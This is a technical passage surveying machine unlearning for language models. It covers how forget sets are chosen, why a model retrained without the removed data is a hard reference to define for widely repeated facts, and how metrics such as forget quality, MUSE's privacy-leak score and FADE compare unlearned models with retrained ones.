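Models can also predict some lyrics without a copy in their training data. Two of the models that Jha and colleagues tested predate another song by The Weeknd, "Drive" (2025), so they are never-trained models for it without any filtering. They still assign high probabilities to parts of the chorus, because the prompt contains nearly the same words as the continuation. If an unlearned model can't continue any of a song's repetitions, unlearning has removed more than retraining without the song would.

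### How the choice of text changes the result

Jha and colleagues measure reproduction by giving a model 100 characters of a work and calculating the probability that it produces exactly the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.1%. For each of six models, they chose up to 50 works with many extractable passages and tried to suppress them.

Jha and colleagues built forget sets in four ways. Two used keyword search, one on part of a pretraining corpus and the other on a smaller corpus from a later stage of training. The third searched the smaller corpus for the longest exact matches. The fourth skipped the search and used the text of the requested works, including the passages in the test. They included this last method as a check on the benchmark, not as a practical method.

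The next table shows averages for the six models after unlearning with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. The middle columns give the reduction in extractable passages. The last column gives the average change in score on six tests of general ability, in percentage points.

| Source of the forget set | Requested works | Other works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 |
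| Keyword search, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 |
| Longest exact matches | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 |
| Text of the requested works | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 |

The search results barely suppressed the works requested for removal and damaged the others slightly more. The works' own text suppressed almost everything, including most of the songs and books nobody had asked to remove.

Jha and colleagues got very different results when they used the same forget sets with two other unlearning methods on three of the models, so the earlier results don't show that the searches found the wrong text. The two methods were RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its earlier predictions with the unwanted words made less likely. Each cell in this table gives the reduction for requested works, then for other works.

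| Method | Keyword search, pretraining text | Text of the requested works |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5% / 18.7% | 100% / 84.9% |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% / 83.5% | 100% / 84.1% |
| RMU | 32.8% / 35.5% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

With UNDIAL, the search results worked almost as well as the works themselves. RMU's average reduction of 32.8% comes almost entirely from one model, where the reduction was 97%, while the other two hardly changed. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of the choice of text from the effect of the amount of training. SimNPO made one pass over the forget set, and the other methods made two. For the largest model, the works' own text supplied 67,323 training passages, compared with 2,737 from the first keyword search.

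No combination strongly suppressed the requested works without also suppressing the others. One reason may be that the methods used Wikipedia text as the material to preserve. They therefore didn't train the model to keep other lyrics, and it may have learned to stop reciting songs in general. Jha and colleagues suggest that works also share some of the text that supports them.

CleanSlate doesn't include a model retrained without the requested works, so it can't show how many of the other songs retraining would have affected. Its forget sets contain passages for an unlearning method to train on, which need not be the documents from which the model learned the song. *Confess What You Know* compares several ways to build forget sets without the original data, including prompting a model to output what it has learned. Such a set may work well for unlearning, but it doesn't identify the documents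 a developer should leave out of a retraining run to produce a never-trained model.

To build a never-trained model for "Never Gonna Give You Up", a developer would have to choose how much matching text to remove. Deleting only full copies of the lyrics would leave the chorus in dozens of other documents. Deleting every document with a five-word match would also remove reviews and news reports that the songwriters may not object to. A compromise is to cut the longer matching passages and keep the rest of each document, since the request concerns the lyrics, not facts about the song. The training data of the Olmo models in CleanSlate is public, so researchers could retrain a small version under several such rules and measure how much of the song each retrained model still reproduces.

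## Why the reference is ill-defined for facts repeated across a corpus

A song has words that a developer can search for. A fact has no fixed wording, and if it is well known, thousands of documents state it, hint at it or take it for granted. Suppose someone asks a developer to make a model forget that Dante was born in Florence. It is unclear which of those documents the never-trained model should do without, and there is an argument that no answer is the right one:

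1. There is no never-trained model until someone fixes the set of documents to leave out.
2. A request to forget a fact or a person does not name a set of documents.
3. If many documents state a fact, a model trained without one of them still learns it.
4. Leaving out every document that states or implies the fact requires a boundary that reasonable people can dispute, and removes much else.
5. Different defensible sets of documents therefore produce never-trained models that give different answers.

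At least one step of this argument fails for some requests, and the never-trained model is a much better standard for those.

### From a request to a set of documents

The never-trained model is a draw from $\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)$, so defining it requires a set $F$ of training data to remove. The fact of where Dante was born does not specify such a set. Defining the reference instead as any model that can't correctly answer where Dante was born would be too broad, because it would include a model trained only on recipes and one with random weights.

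Fixing $F$ may not be enough to define the reference. If $F$ is large, the developer also has to decide whether to retrain for as many steps as before, repeating some documents, or for fewer steps.

Many requests do name documents, which is an obvious objection to the second step. A user can ask a company to delete everything under one account, and a publisher can supply a list of articles. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe that deletion laws tend to have concrete scopes of this kind, but that training data is rarely sorted by the person it concerns. They consider someone who asks a company to remove their photographs from an image generator's training data. The forget set could contain only pictures of that person alone, or it could also include family photos and other people's photos with the person in the background.

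Requests to forget knowledge are even vaguer. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. A request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves unclear whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

A developer could adopt a rule that turns such requests into sets. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a function that assigns every text to a domain, such as Harry Potter, and puts all the texts in that domain into the forget set. This gives a definite answer, but only because the function settles disputed cases, such as whether a travel article with one paragraph about a Harry Potter studio tour belongs to the domain. For a single statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old", the paper's forget set contains only exact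 matches.

Xu and colleagues also define an "ideal" forget set, which adds paraphrases and logical consequences from outside the corpus. They want the unlearned model to withhold the information however someone phrases the question. But deleting texts from a corpus that doesn't contain them changes nothing:

$$D \setminus F_{\text{ideal}} = D \setminus F_{\text{real}}.$$

The larger set can guide an unlearning method, but both sets have the same never-trained model. If the corpus contains "Ron is sixteen", that sentence falls outside both sets as the paper formally defines them, so the never-trained model is still trained on it. *KUDA* (2026) does not distinguish data from knowledge in its terminology. It uses "forgetting knowledge" as another name for the forget set, then takes the model retrained without that data as its "golden baseline".

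### One document among ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 documents say that Dante was born in Florence, and the forget set contains one of them. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, offer a way to measure how much one document matters. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, and let $M(f, x)$ be the accuracy with which model $f$ predicts each token of document $x$ from the tokens before it. The counterfactual memorization of $x$ is

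$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\, x \in S}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \subset D,\, x \notin S'}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big].$$

The first term averages over models trained on random subsets of the corpus that include $x$, and the second over models trained on subsets that don't, which are never-trained models for $x$. Averaging is necessary because the randomness in a single pair of training runs would outweigh the effect of one document. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three corpora, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), for example, still uses this definition.

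A short calculation shows why the score falls toward zero for duplicated text. Suppose a document has $k$ copies in the corpus, counting itself, and a model predicts it with accuracy $a$ if it trained on at least one copy and $b$ if it trained on none. Models that trained on $x$ always have accuracy $a$. A model that did not train on $x$ has accuracy $b$ only if its random quarter of the corpus also missed the other $k-1$ copies, which has a probability of about $0.75^{k-1}$. Therefore

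$$\mathrm{mem}(x) \approx (a-b) \times 0.75^{\,k-1}.$$

If $a-b$ is 0.4, the score is 0.4 for a unique document, 0.3 with two copies, 0.03 with ten and 0.002 with twenty. Real scores also fall, but more slowly if extra copies keep improving the model's accuracy. About 38,000 of the two million news articles in one corpus had near-duplicates, and among these the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. Stock-option notices that differed mainly in company and prices scored about 0.036, while a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28.

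Documents can share a fact without sharing wording. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much training on one document improves predictions of another. Training on an article about a Butterball turkey recall raised accuracy on that article by 21 percentage points, but on another outlet's less detailed report of the recall by only 3.6. The model probably learned mostly the article's own wording and details, such as lot codes and sell-by dates.

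A low score can mean either that the model predicts the text well without having trained on it, as with "Paris is a city in France", or that it predicts the text badly even after training on it. The formula can also score a group of documents, by comparing models trained on the whole group with models trained on none of it. In the example, grouping all ten copies returns the score to 0.4, but someone has to choose which documents belong in the group.

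Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied facts instead of passages. They used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of training text. They counted a document as relevant to a trivia question if it mentioned both the question's main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

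People who had the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts were not inherently harder. The ranking of facts by number of relevant documents was also similar across web corpora, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is common in one corpus is usually common in the others.

If accuracy rises steadily between those two points, it gains about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. Removing one of 10,000 documents would then lower accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The DUSK experiment, which dropped one document in five, gave a similar result on a small scale.

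The third step fails for a private person with a single web page. It may also fail for a fact with two or three sources, or when the model learned the fact mostly from one source. If 9,999 of the 10,000 documents mention Dante's birthplace in passing and the other is a detailed biography, deleting the biography may remove much of what else the model learned about him, but the model will still give Florence as his birthplace.

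### Facts the model never learned

Rare facts commonly pose a different problem, which is that the original model may not know them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a fact's average effect on the weights during training is proportional to how often it appears, and that later updates from more common material often overwrite it. If the original model trained on a fact without learning it, it answers questions about that fact in much the same way as the never-trained model. The right response to an unlearning request is then to leave the model's answers unchanged.

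Applying an unlearning method anyway can do a lot of damage. *Confess What You Know* tested this with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. It trained the model on ten question-answer pairs about each author and withheld five others. It then ran gradient ascent separately on two unlearning requests. One listed five of the ten known facts about each author, and the other added the five withheld facts. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of correct answers, before unlearning and after 60 steps.

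| Request | Known facts in the request | Known facts left out of it | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Known facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Known and never-seen facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Adding never-seen facts to the unlearning request barely changed how much of the intended material the model forgot, but it greatly increased the damage to everything else. Yet the never-trained model is the same for both requests, because the extra facts were not in the training data.

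The paper explains the damage with a standard approximation. After one step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ with step size $\eta$, the training loss on some other data $R$ changes by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(R) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F,\, g_R\rangle,$$

where $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the loss on each set. The inner product is large when the change that makes $F$ less likely also makes $R$ less likely. It was much larger for never-seen facts than for known ones. The researchers' explanation is that the model has no specific memory of a never-seen fact for the method to erase, so the update falls on what the model uses to answer questions in general.

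The middle column also shows that the choice of reference changes how a result is judged. *Confess What You Know* treats the facts left out of the request as leaks, because they concern the same people and the model still gives them. But a model retrained on everything except the requested pairs would still reproduce those facts, so by that standard their fall from 0.996 to 0.624 is damage.

### Every document that gives the fact away

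If deleting one document that states a fact isn't enough, a developer can try deleting every document that states it. Kandpal and colleagues came close to this. They sorted trivia questions into bands by the number of relevant documents in C4 (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), sampled 100 questions from each band and deleted every document relevant to those questions. This removed about 30% of C4. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest and compared it with one trained on all of C4.

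The retrained model did much worse than the original on common facts. This is good evidence that the original model had learned those facts from the deleted documents. It isn't quite conclusive, because the retrained model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The deletions made little difference on rare facts, but these are a weak control because both models answered them poorly, leaving accuracy little room to fall. A third model trained with a random 30% of C4 removed would have separated the two effects.

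Much of the deletion was probably unnecessary. Kandpal and colleagues read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some of it, and 40% contained nothing useful. A partly useful page might name the Chrysler Building's architect without giving its height, when the question asks which of that architect's New York buildings was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. These percentages give every question equal weight, but common facts account for most of the deleted text, so the true share of unnecessary deletions could be higher or lower.

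The method also misses documents. A page saying that Dante was exiled from his native city and never saw the Arno again doesn't contain the word "Florence", but a reader who knows which city lies on the Arno can work out the answer. The deleted pages also contained many other facts about medieval Italy, including its painters and politics. Kandpal and colleagues tested only the questions whose documents they had removed, so their results don't show how many of those other facts the model lost.

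A language model could read each document and cut only the sentences that reveal the birthplace, which would avoid most of the waste. But someone would still have to tell it what counts as revealing the birthplace. "Dante was born in Florence" clearly does, and "the Florentine poet Dante" nearly does. A sentence about Dante's exile by the city's government is a strong hint. A map showing which city lies on the Arno reveals the birthplace only when combined with other information, and deleting the map would remove knowledge that has little to do with Dante.

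The same problem arises with images. Bogen and colleagues ask what a developer should delete so that an image generator can't draw Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and human figures would probably work, but would remove far more than anyone asked for. They conclude that retraining from scratch involves "difficult, if not arbitrary, trade-offs" in deciding what to delete.

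Their example of a narrow boundary is CommonCanvas, a model trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data contained no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw something very like him because the data included photographs people had taken and shared from places such as Disney World. CommonCanvas is therefore a proper never-trained model for Disney's own pictures, but not for Mickey Mouse as a character.

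### When the choice of documents changes the answer

The BLOOM results give a rough idea of how much the choice of documents can matter for Dante's birthplace. The table assumes that accuracy changes by 10 percentage points for each tenfold change in the number of documents, and that a retrained model would follow the same curve.

| Documents deleted | Documents left | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
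| 1 | 9,999 | 55% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 55% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 35% |
| 9,990 | 10 | 25% |

These figures are averages over many facts with the same number of documents, so they can't predict the answer to any one question. If a third of the relevant documents state the answer, as in the sample that Kandpal and colleagues read, 10,000 relevant documents contain about 3,300 real sources. The table also doesn't include the case where every source is deleted. A model with no sources left might still name Florence, because Florence is a likely birthplace for a medieval Italian poet.

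A filter that finds 90% of the documents and one that finds 99.9% are both thorough by ordinary standards, but the never-trained models they produce would differ by 20 points. The gap between the exact filter and the strictest one was even larger when Liu and colleagues deleted memorized passages.

But different forget sets don't always lead to different answers. When the question is where Dante was born, deleting one document or a hundred makes practically no difference. If every reasonable reading of a request falls within that range, the developer can pick any of them, and an unlearned model that no longer knows his birthplace has forgotten too much. At the other extreme, a random identifier that appears on one page has only one plausible forget set. The fifth step holds for requests between these extremes, where one reasonable reading leaves plenty of sources in the corpus and another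 leaves almost none.

### A corpus without Harry Potter and a world without Harry Potter

Even if a developer finds every document about Harry Potter, deleting them all before training may not produce the model that people have in mind. A model that has never encountered Harry Potter could be one trained on the rest of today's web, or one trained on the web that would have existed if J. K. Rowling had never written the books.

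The first corpus has holes in it. Deleting the documents would remove most biographies of the films' actors and many reviews of other fantasy novels that mention the series. The text that remains was still written by people who lived in a world with Harry Potter, so it includes parents explaining why they named a daughter Hermione and office workers calling outsiders "Muggles". In the second corpus, the actors would have had other careers, and reviewers would have compared new fantasy novels with something else. The two models would probably answer some questions differently:

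| Question | Corpus without the documents | World without the books |
|---|---|---|
| What is a Muggle? | An outsider, learned from general use | Perhaps old jazz slang for cannabis |
| What is Daniel Radcliffe known for? | Little or nothing, or a guess | Whatever he did instead |
| Which children's fantasy series sold best in the 2000s? | Another series, which is wrong | Another series, which may be right |

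The usual definition of unlearning changes the training data and leaves the world as it is, so the never-trained model is one trained on the real corpus without the target text. Someone who wants a model that has "never heard of Harry Potter" may well be imagining a world without the books, but nobody can train on what people would have written in that world, because nobody knows what it would have said. For a private person with one web page, the difference hardly matters, because little else on the web would have been different without that page.

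Copyright law has a version of this problem, and Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, defines a corpus that lies between the two. Cohen starts with a graph of works, with an edge from work $c$ to work $w$ if $w$ stems from $c$ in the sense that matters for copyright. Every work stems from itself. If $E$ is the set of edges, the corpus without $c$ is

$$\mathrm{scrub}(D, c) = (w \in D : (c, w) \notin E).$$

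For a novel, this deletes the book and derivative works such as fan fiction. A page that reports when the novel came out can stay, because copyright protects expression, not facts or ideas. Like the world without the books, the scrubbed corpus lacks works that exist only because of the novel, but unlike that world, it also lacks whatever people would have written in their place. Someone also has to draw the graph, and Cohen acknowledges that developers would need to work with it in practice.

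Cohen calls a dataset golden if at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. For example, it could contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or one parody of it, but not both. In a golden dataset, deleting one document removes all the protected expression taken from a given work, so the third step of the argument fails for expression. That step can still hold for facts, because any number of documents may repeat them in their own words. Web corpora are far from golden because they contain many copies and quotations.

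The choice of counterfactual can affect a lawsuit. An AI company accused of copying might retrain its model without the plaintiff's work and show that it still produces something similar. Bogen and colleagues call this argument "tempting but incorrect", because the model may have learned the material from other copies or from derivative works. Cohen cites legal scholars who make the related point that a defendant can't escape liability by showing that it would otherwise have copied the work from elsewhere. Retraining on a corpus scrubbed of those sources too is less open to this objection than removing only the plaintiff's copy.

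### What each position gives up

Yoon and colleagues accept much of this argument but don't see it as a problem for the never-trained model. They think the standard is sound whenever the data is specified precisely, and that a request to forget a fact is a different task that needs a different name. Their main point is that such a request describes what the model should or shouldn't output, which is a matter of policy. They regard the difficulty of choosing a forget set for it as secondary. If the retained documents give Dante's birthplace as Florence, a correctly unlearned model should too.

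Specifying precisely which data to unlearn keeps the definition clear, but it gives up much of what people want from unlearning. Suppose a woman's home address appears on three websites and she gets one of them removed from the training data. A model that still gives out her address can pass the test. The definition can also require developers to remove things they would like to keep. Yoon and colleagues describe a company that improves its model's mathematics by training on another company's outputs without permission. To unlearn those outputs, the model must lose any part of the improvement that a model retrained without them would lack, even on problems that never appeared in them. Even a precise specification needs a rule about near-copies.

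Bogen and colleagues are more doubtful about the standard itself. They distinguish removal (training without certain data) from suppression (stopping a model from producing certain outputs). Neither guarantees the other. A model retrained without a phone number might still produce it because it has learned what phone numbers look like, while a filter that blocks the number leaves the model's weights unchanged. The law sometimes requires only one. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court that let Google satisfy certain requests by hiding search results in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

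On this view, developers can't expect a single method or reference model to satisfy both kinds of request. Suppression can't be complete, because a filter has to recognize Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him. The filter may also block lawful parodies. Removal has a clearer meaning, but developers would have to defend their choice of documents to whoever made the request.

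In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish data-level unlearning, which aims for a model that never trained on certain texts, from knowledge-level unlearning, which aims to erase everything a model could learn or derive from them. They argue that copyright and safety requests often call for knowledge-level unlearning. For example, someone who asks for a model to forget a novel may expect it to get worse at writing fan fiction based on the novel.

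Jia and colleagues tested whether models that unlearn a forget set also forget related text. They generated text to which a model assigned a higher probability after a little training on the forget set, then altered it to make it less like the original sentences. They unlearned a fantasy novel, toxic comments and material about biological weapons from three models, and scored the results on both the forget set and the generated text. The average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1% of cases, and mostly suggested that the models had forgotten less of the generated text. But the researchers did not compare these models with one retrained without the forget set, which they considered too expensive. A model that had never trained on the novel might also do well on fan fiction about it, having learned about the characters elsewhere. They acknowledge that the forget set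 may cover only part of what people want removed, since similar information can appear in the rest of the data.

If forgetting means removing knowledge, the never-trained model cannot be the standard for success when other documents contain the same knowledge. A model retrained without the documents to be forgotten would still learn Dante's birthplace from the others, so a method that erases this fact must deliberately produce a model that differs from the retrained one. Its developers then need their own rule for which paraphrases and implications to erase, and for how much legitimate knowledge they are willing to lose.

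*Confess What You Know* takes this approach furthest. It counts a fact as memorized if the model repeats it consistently when asked, regardless of its source. By this definition, a false birthday that a model regularly gives for a real person is also a target for unlearning. That date may not appear in any training document, in which case there is nothing to leave out of a retraining run.

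## Differences among retrained models and how to compare with them

Never-trained models can differ even when the same documents are left out of their training. Two such models might give different false birthdays for the same forgotten author, and neither is the right one to copy. Judging an unlearned model therefore requires knowing roughly how much never-trained models vary.

### What changes between retraining runs

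The random seed determines the starting weights of a pretraining reference and the order of its training data. A fine-tuning reference starts from the base model's weights, so the seed mainly affects the data order. Fixing the seed removes most, but not all, of this randomness. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, note that some operations on their graphics cards could vary slightly between runs even with the same seed.

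Developers also have to decide what, if anything, replaces the removed data. Maini and colleagues did not replace it, so their retrained models get fewer updates. With five passes in batches of 32, the original TOFU model gets 625 updates, and a model trained without 20 of the authors gets about 563. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model that should not know Korean on only the English half of the data. For a model that should not know multiplication or division, they replaced those problems with more English web text, so it trained for as many steps as the original.

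If training has several stages, the developer also has to choose their order and whether to reuse the old post-training examples. The developer can settle these choices in advance because they are part of the training procedure. But no seed is more correct than another, so the only way to account for the seed is to train several models and see how much they vary.

### How much the models vary

Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers per task with different seeds and applied each unlearning method to every model ten times. Models retrained without the unwanted images typically varied less than the unlearned models, and most of the variation among unlearned models came from the seed used in the original training.

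Most papers start from one original model and repeat only the unlearning. If researchers train $I$ original models and unlearn each one $J$ times, the variance of their average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances due to training and to unlearning. For a method called UNSIR, these averaged 38.6 and 22.9 for accuracy on the forgotten class, in squared percentage points. Unlearning one model ten times gives an average with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Unlearning ten models once each reduces it to 2.5.

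Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B and five training seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the scores covered nearly the whole possible range. Each fine-tuning run took about ten minutes, so there is little excuse for using a single seed in experiments of this size.

Retrained models can also give the same wrong answer. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) prompted image generators that had never trained on Van Gogh's style to imitate it. The images were wrong in a consistent way across seeds, with a lot of brown and blue, and wavy backgrounds. Two unlearning methods that a style classifier rated 98% and 100% successful produced images with no consistent style.

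To compare whole distributions of answers, Cho and colleagues propose a distance called FADE. If $p_R$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities that the never-trained and unlearned models give to an answer $x$, then for each question

$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_R}\left[\log\frac{p_R(x)}{p_U(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_U}\left[\log\frac{p_U(x)}{p_R(x)}\right].$$

They estimate each term by sampling 100 answers. Suppose the never-trained model names a forgotten author's father as a teacher 70% of the time and a farmer 30% of the time, while the unlearned model splits evenly. The distance between the two models is 0.17. If a second never-trained model splits 60 to 40, its distance from the first is 0.04, so the unlearned model is further from the first than a change of seed alone would explain. Cho and colleagues include this kind of baseline, using models that differ only in training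 randomness. On TOFU, many unlearning methods left the model further from the never-trained model than it had been before unlearning.

### Forget quality and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

TOFU's own comparison, called forget quality, uses one never-trained model and works in four steps:

1. Calculate the truth ratio of every forget-set question for the unlearned model, and again for the never-trained model.
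2. For each model, find the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $t$, for every value of $t$. Call these shares $F_U(t)$ and $F_R(t)$.
3. Find the largest gap between them, $D = \max_t |F_U(t) - F_R(t)|$. If half of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8, but only 30% of the never-trained model's are, $D$ is at least 0.2.
4. Calculate the p-value for this gap. This is the forget quality, and Maini and colleagues treat values below 0.05 as a detectable difference.

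Steps 3 and 4 are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. With $n$ questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* gives the approximation

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

The p-value therefore depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of 0.40 with 40 questions, 0.0007 with 200, and about two in ten million with 400. A method can pass when forgetting two authors and fail when forgetting ten, even if its answers differ from the never-trained model's by the same amount. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) makes this point and reports that every method it compared scored worse when the forget set grew from two authors to ten. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved forget quality to an appendix because the score was so sensitive and often very low.

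To test the measure on models whose relationship they knew, Maini and colleagues compared never-trained models with different forget sets, using only questions about authors that neither model had trained on. The next table also includes a comparison with the original model. The gaps in its last column are calculated from the p-values.

| Llama-2-7B models | Questions | p-value | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
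| Trained without 20 authors and without 10 | 200 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Trained without 20 authors and without 2 | 40 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Trained without 10 authors and without 2 | 40 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Trained without 20 authors and on all 200 | 400 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.33 |

The test easily distinguishes the original model from the never-trained one but does not distinguish never-trained models from one another. The gaps between never-trained models are not zero, so an unlearned model shouldn't need a gap of zero either. The p-values are high partly because the test assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions, and a question with an easily guessed answer is likely to have a similar truth ratio in both. Large gaps are therefore rarer than they would be with independent samples, which makes the test too lenient.

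A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference between two sets of truth ratios. It doesn't mean that the models give similar answers, for several reasons:

- The test ignores which ratio belongs to which question. An unlearned model could favor the right answer about Hsiao's father and the wrong one about Hsiao's birthplace, while the never-trained model does the reverse, and the two would look the same.
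- A broken model can pass. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* lists a method that scored 0.58 with two authors to forget, but classes the resulting model as collapsed.
- Two p-values above 0.05 are a poor basis for a ranking. A method with 0.9 has not necessarily forgotten better than one with 0.4.

The result also depends on the answers used to calculate the truth ratio. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget two authors. Forget quality, which they report as a logarithm, rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced one author's book titles and parents' jobs word for word, so a rising score isn't evidence that the model is forgetting. When they used the original answers instead of paraphrases, the score was −31.05. They describe these as base-10 logarithms, but with 40 questions the score can't go below about −23 on that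 scale, so they may be natural logarithms. On either scale, −5.03 is a p-value below 0.05, so the test still detected a difference.

A low p-value is also ambiguous. The unlearned model may still retain the answers, or it may be less likely to give them than a never-trained model would be.

### MUSE's privacy-leak score

The score in *MUSE* does distinguish these two failures. It tests whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was once in the training data. An attack called Min-K% Prob rates each passage by the probabilities the model gives to the least likely words in it, since a model usually gives higher probabilities to text it trained on. *MUSE* applies this attack to passages from the forget set and to similar text that none of the models trained on.

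They summarize the result as an AUC. In their figures, this is the chance that a random forget-set passage looks less like training data than a random held-out passage. It is near 0 for the original model, about 0.5 if the two kinds of text look alike, and near 1 if the model finds the forgotten text stranger than text it has never trained on. The privacy-leak score is

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{never-trained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{never-trained}}}.$$

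A negative score means too little forgetting and a positive one too much. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and 5%.

On their news task, the never-trained model had an AUC of 0.47, so an unlearned model passes with an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.49. The original model scored −99.8%. A version of gradient ascent that also trains on retained articles scored 108.1%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. That model rates the forgotten articles as less likely than nearly any unseen article, so an outsider can pick them out almost as reliably as before unlearning. (The results table labels one score of 109.6% as too little forgetting, which contradicts the formula.)

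Comparing with the never-trained model corrects for differences between the two sets of text, but the score also depends on the peculiarities of the one model that Lee and colleagues retrained. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.52 scores 10.6% against their reference and fails. If retraining with another seed gave a reference AUC of 0.50, the same unlearned model would score 4% and pass.

The score also needs a separate test of the model's usefulness, because plain gradient ascent scored 5.2% on the news task, just outside the accepted range, even though it had ruined the model.

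### When a lower score is worse

Suppose a never-trained model answers 24% of the forget-set questions correctly, thanks to cues and other documents, and an unlearned model answers 2%. If lower scores are treated as better, the unlearned model ranks well ahead of one that scores 23%, even though 23% is much closer to the never-trained model's score. If there are 100 questions and the never-trained model has an independent 24% chance on each, it will get two or fewer right less than once in a billion attempts.

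The unlearned model has therefore overshot the reference. If the original model scored 90%, its score had to fall 66 points to match the reference, but unlearning lowered it by 88 points, a third more than needed.

A model that scores this low by avoiding the right answers reveals them. On yes/no questions, anyone could reverse the replies of a model that is right 2% of the time and be right 98% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the option the model never picks would be the most likely answer.

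*MUSE* treats overshooting inconsistently. Its privacy-leak score penalizes overshooting, but the paper describes most methods as performing exceptionally well at removing memorized text and knowledge, including methods that scored 0 on those measures. It also reports the loss of usefulness.

A better measure is the distance between the unlearned model's score and the reference score, in either direction. If the reference scores 24%, a model that scores 2% is 22 points away and one that scores 23% is 1 point away. The spread among retrained models shows which distances matter. If five never-trained models score between 21% and 27%, an unlearned model at 22% is within the range and one at 2% is far outside it.

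Matching the average is not enough either. An unlearned model could score 24% by reproducing 24 memorized phone numbers and failing every question that a never-trained model could guess. Comparing the models question by question would reveal this. Ideally, the comparison would include several never-trained models, because any one of them may get a particular question right by luck. Organizers of a 2023 unlearning competition for image models recommended more than 500 such models, but Maini and colleagues consider that many infeasible for large language models.

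### Training order and retrain equivalence

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that a popular family of methods, which they call local, can't reliably reach the reference. A local method updates the model using only gradients computed on the forget set, without retained data or a record of how the model was trained. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local in their basic forms.

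The proof concerns a simple kind of model, linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and end up with somewhat different weights because of the order. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between their weights after $t$ steps, then

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0,$$

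where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ depends only on the forget set and the step size. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set. If a step enlarges it by 10%, fifty steps enlarge it 117 times. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and after enough steps they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

One objection is that models trained in different orders should have different references, since the order of training is part of the procedure. The method would still fail with separate references, because the distance between the two references is fixed while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing. A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies only after enough steps, and gradient ascent eventually ruins a model anyway. Developers stop early in practice, so what matters is whether the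 models diverge within a few steps.

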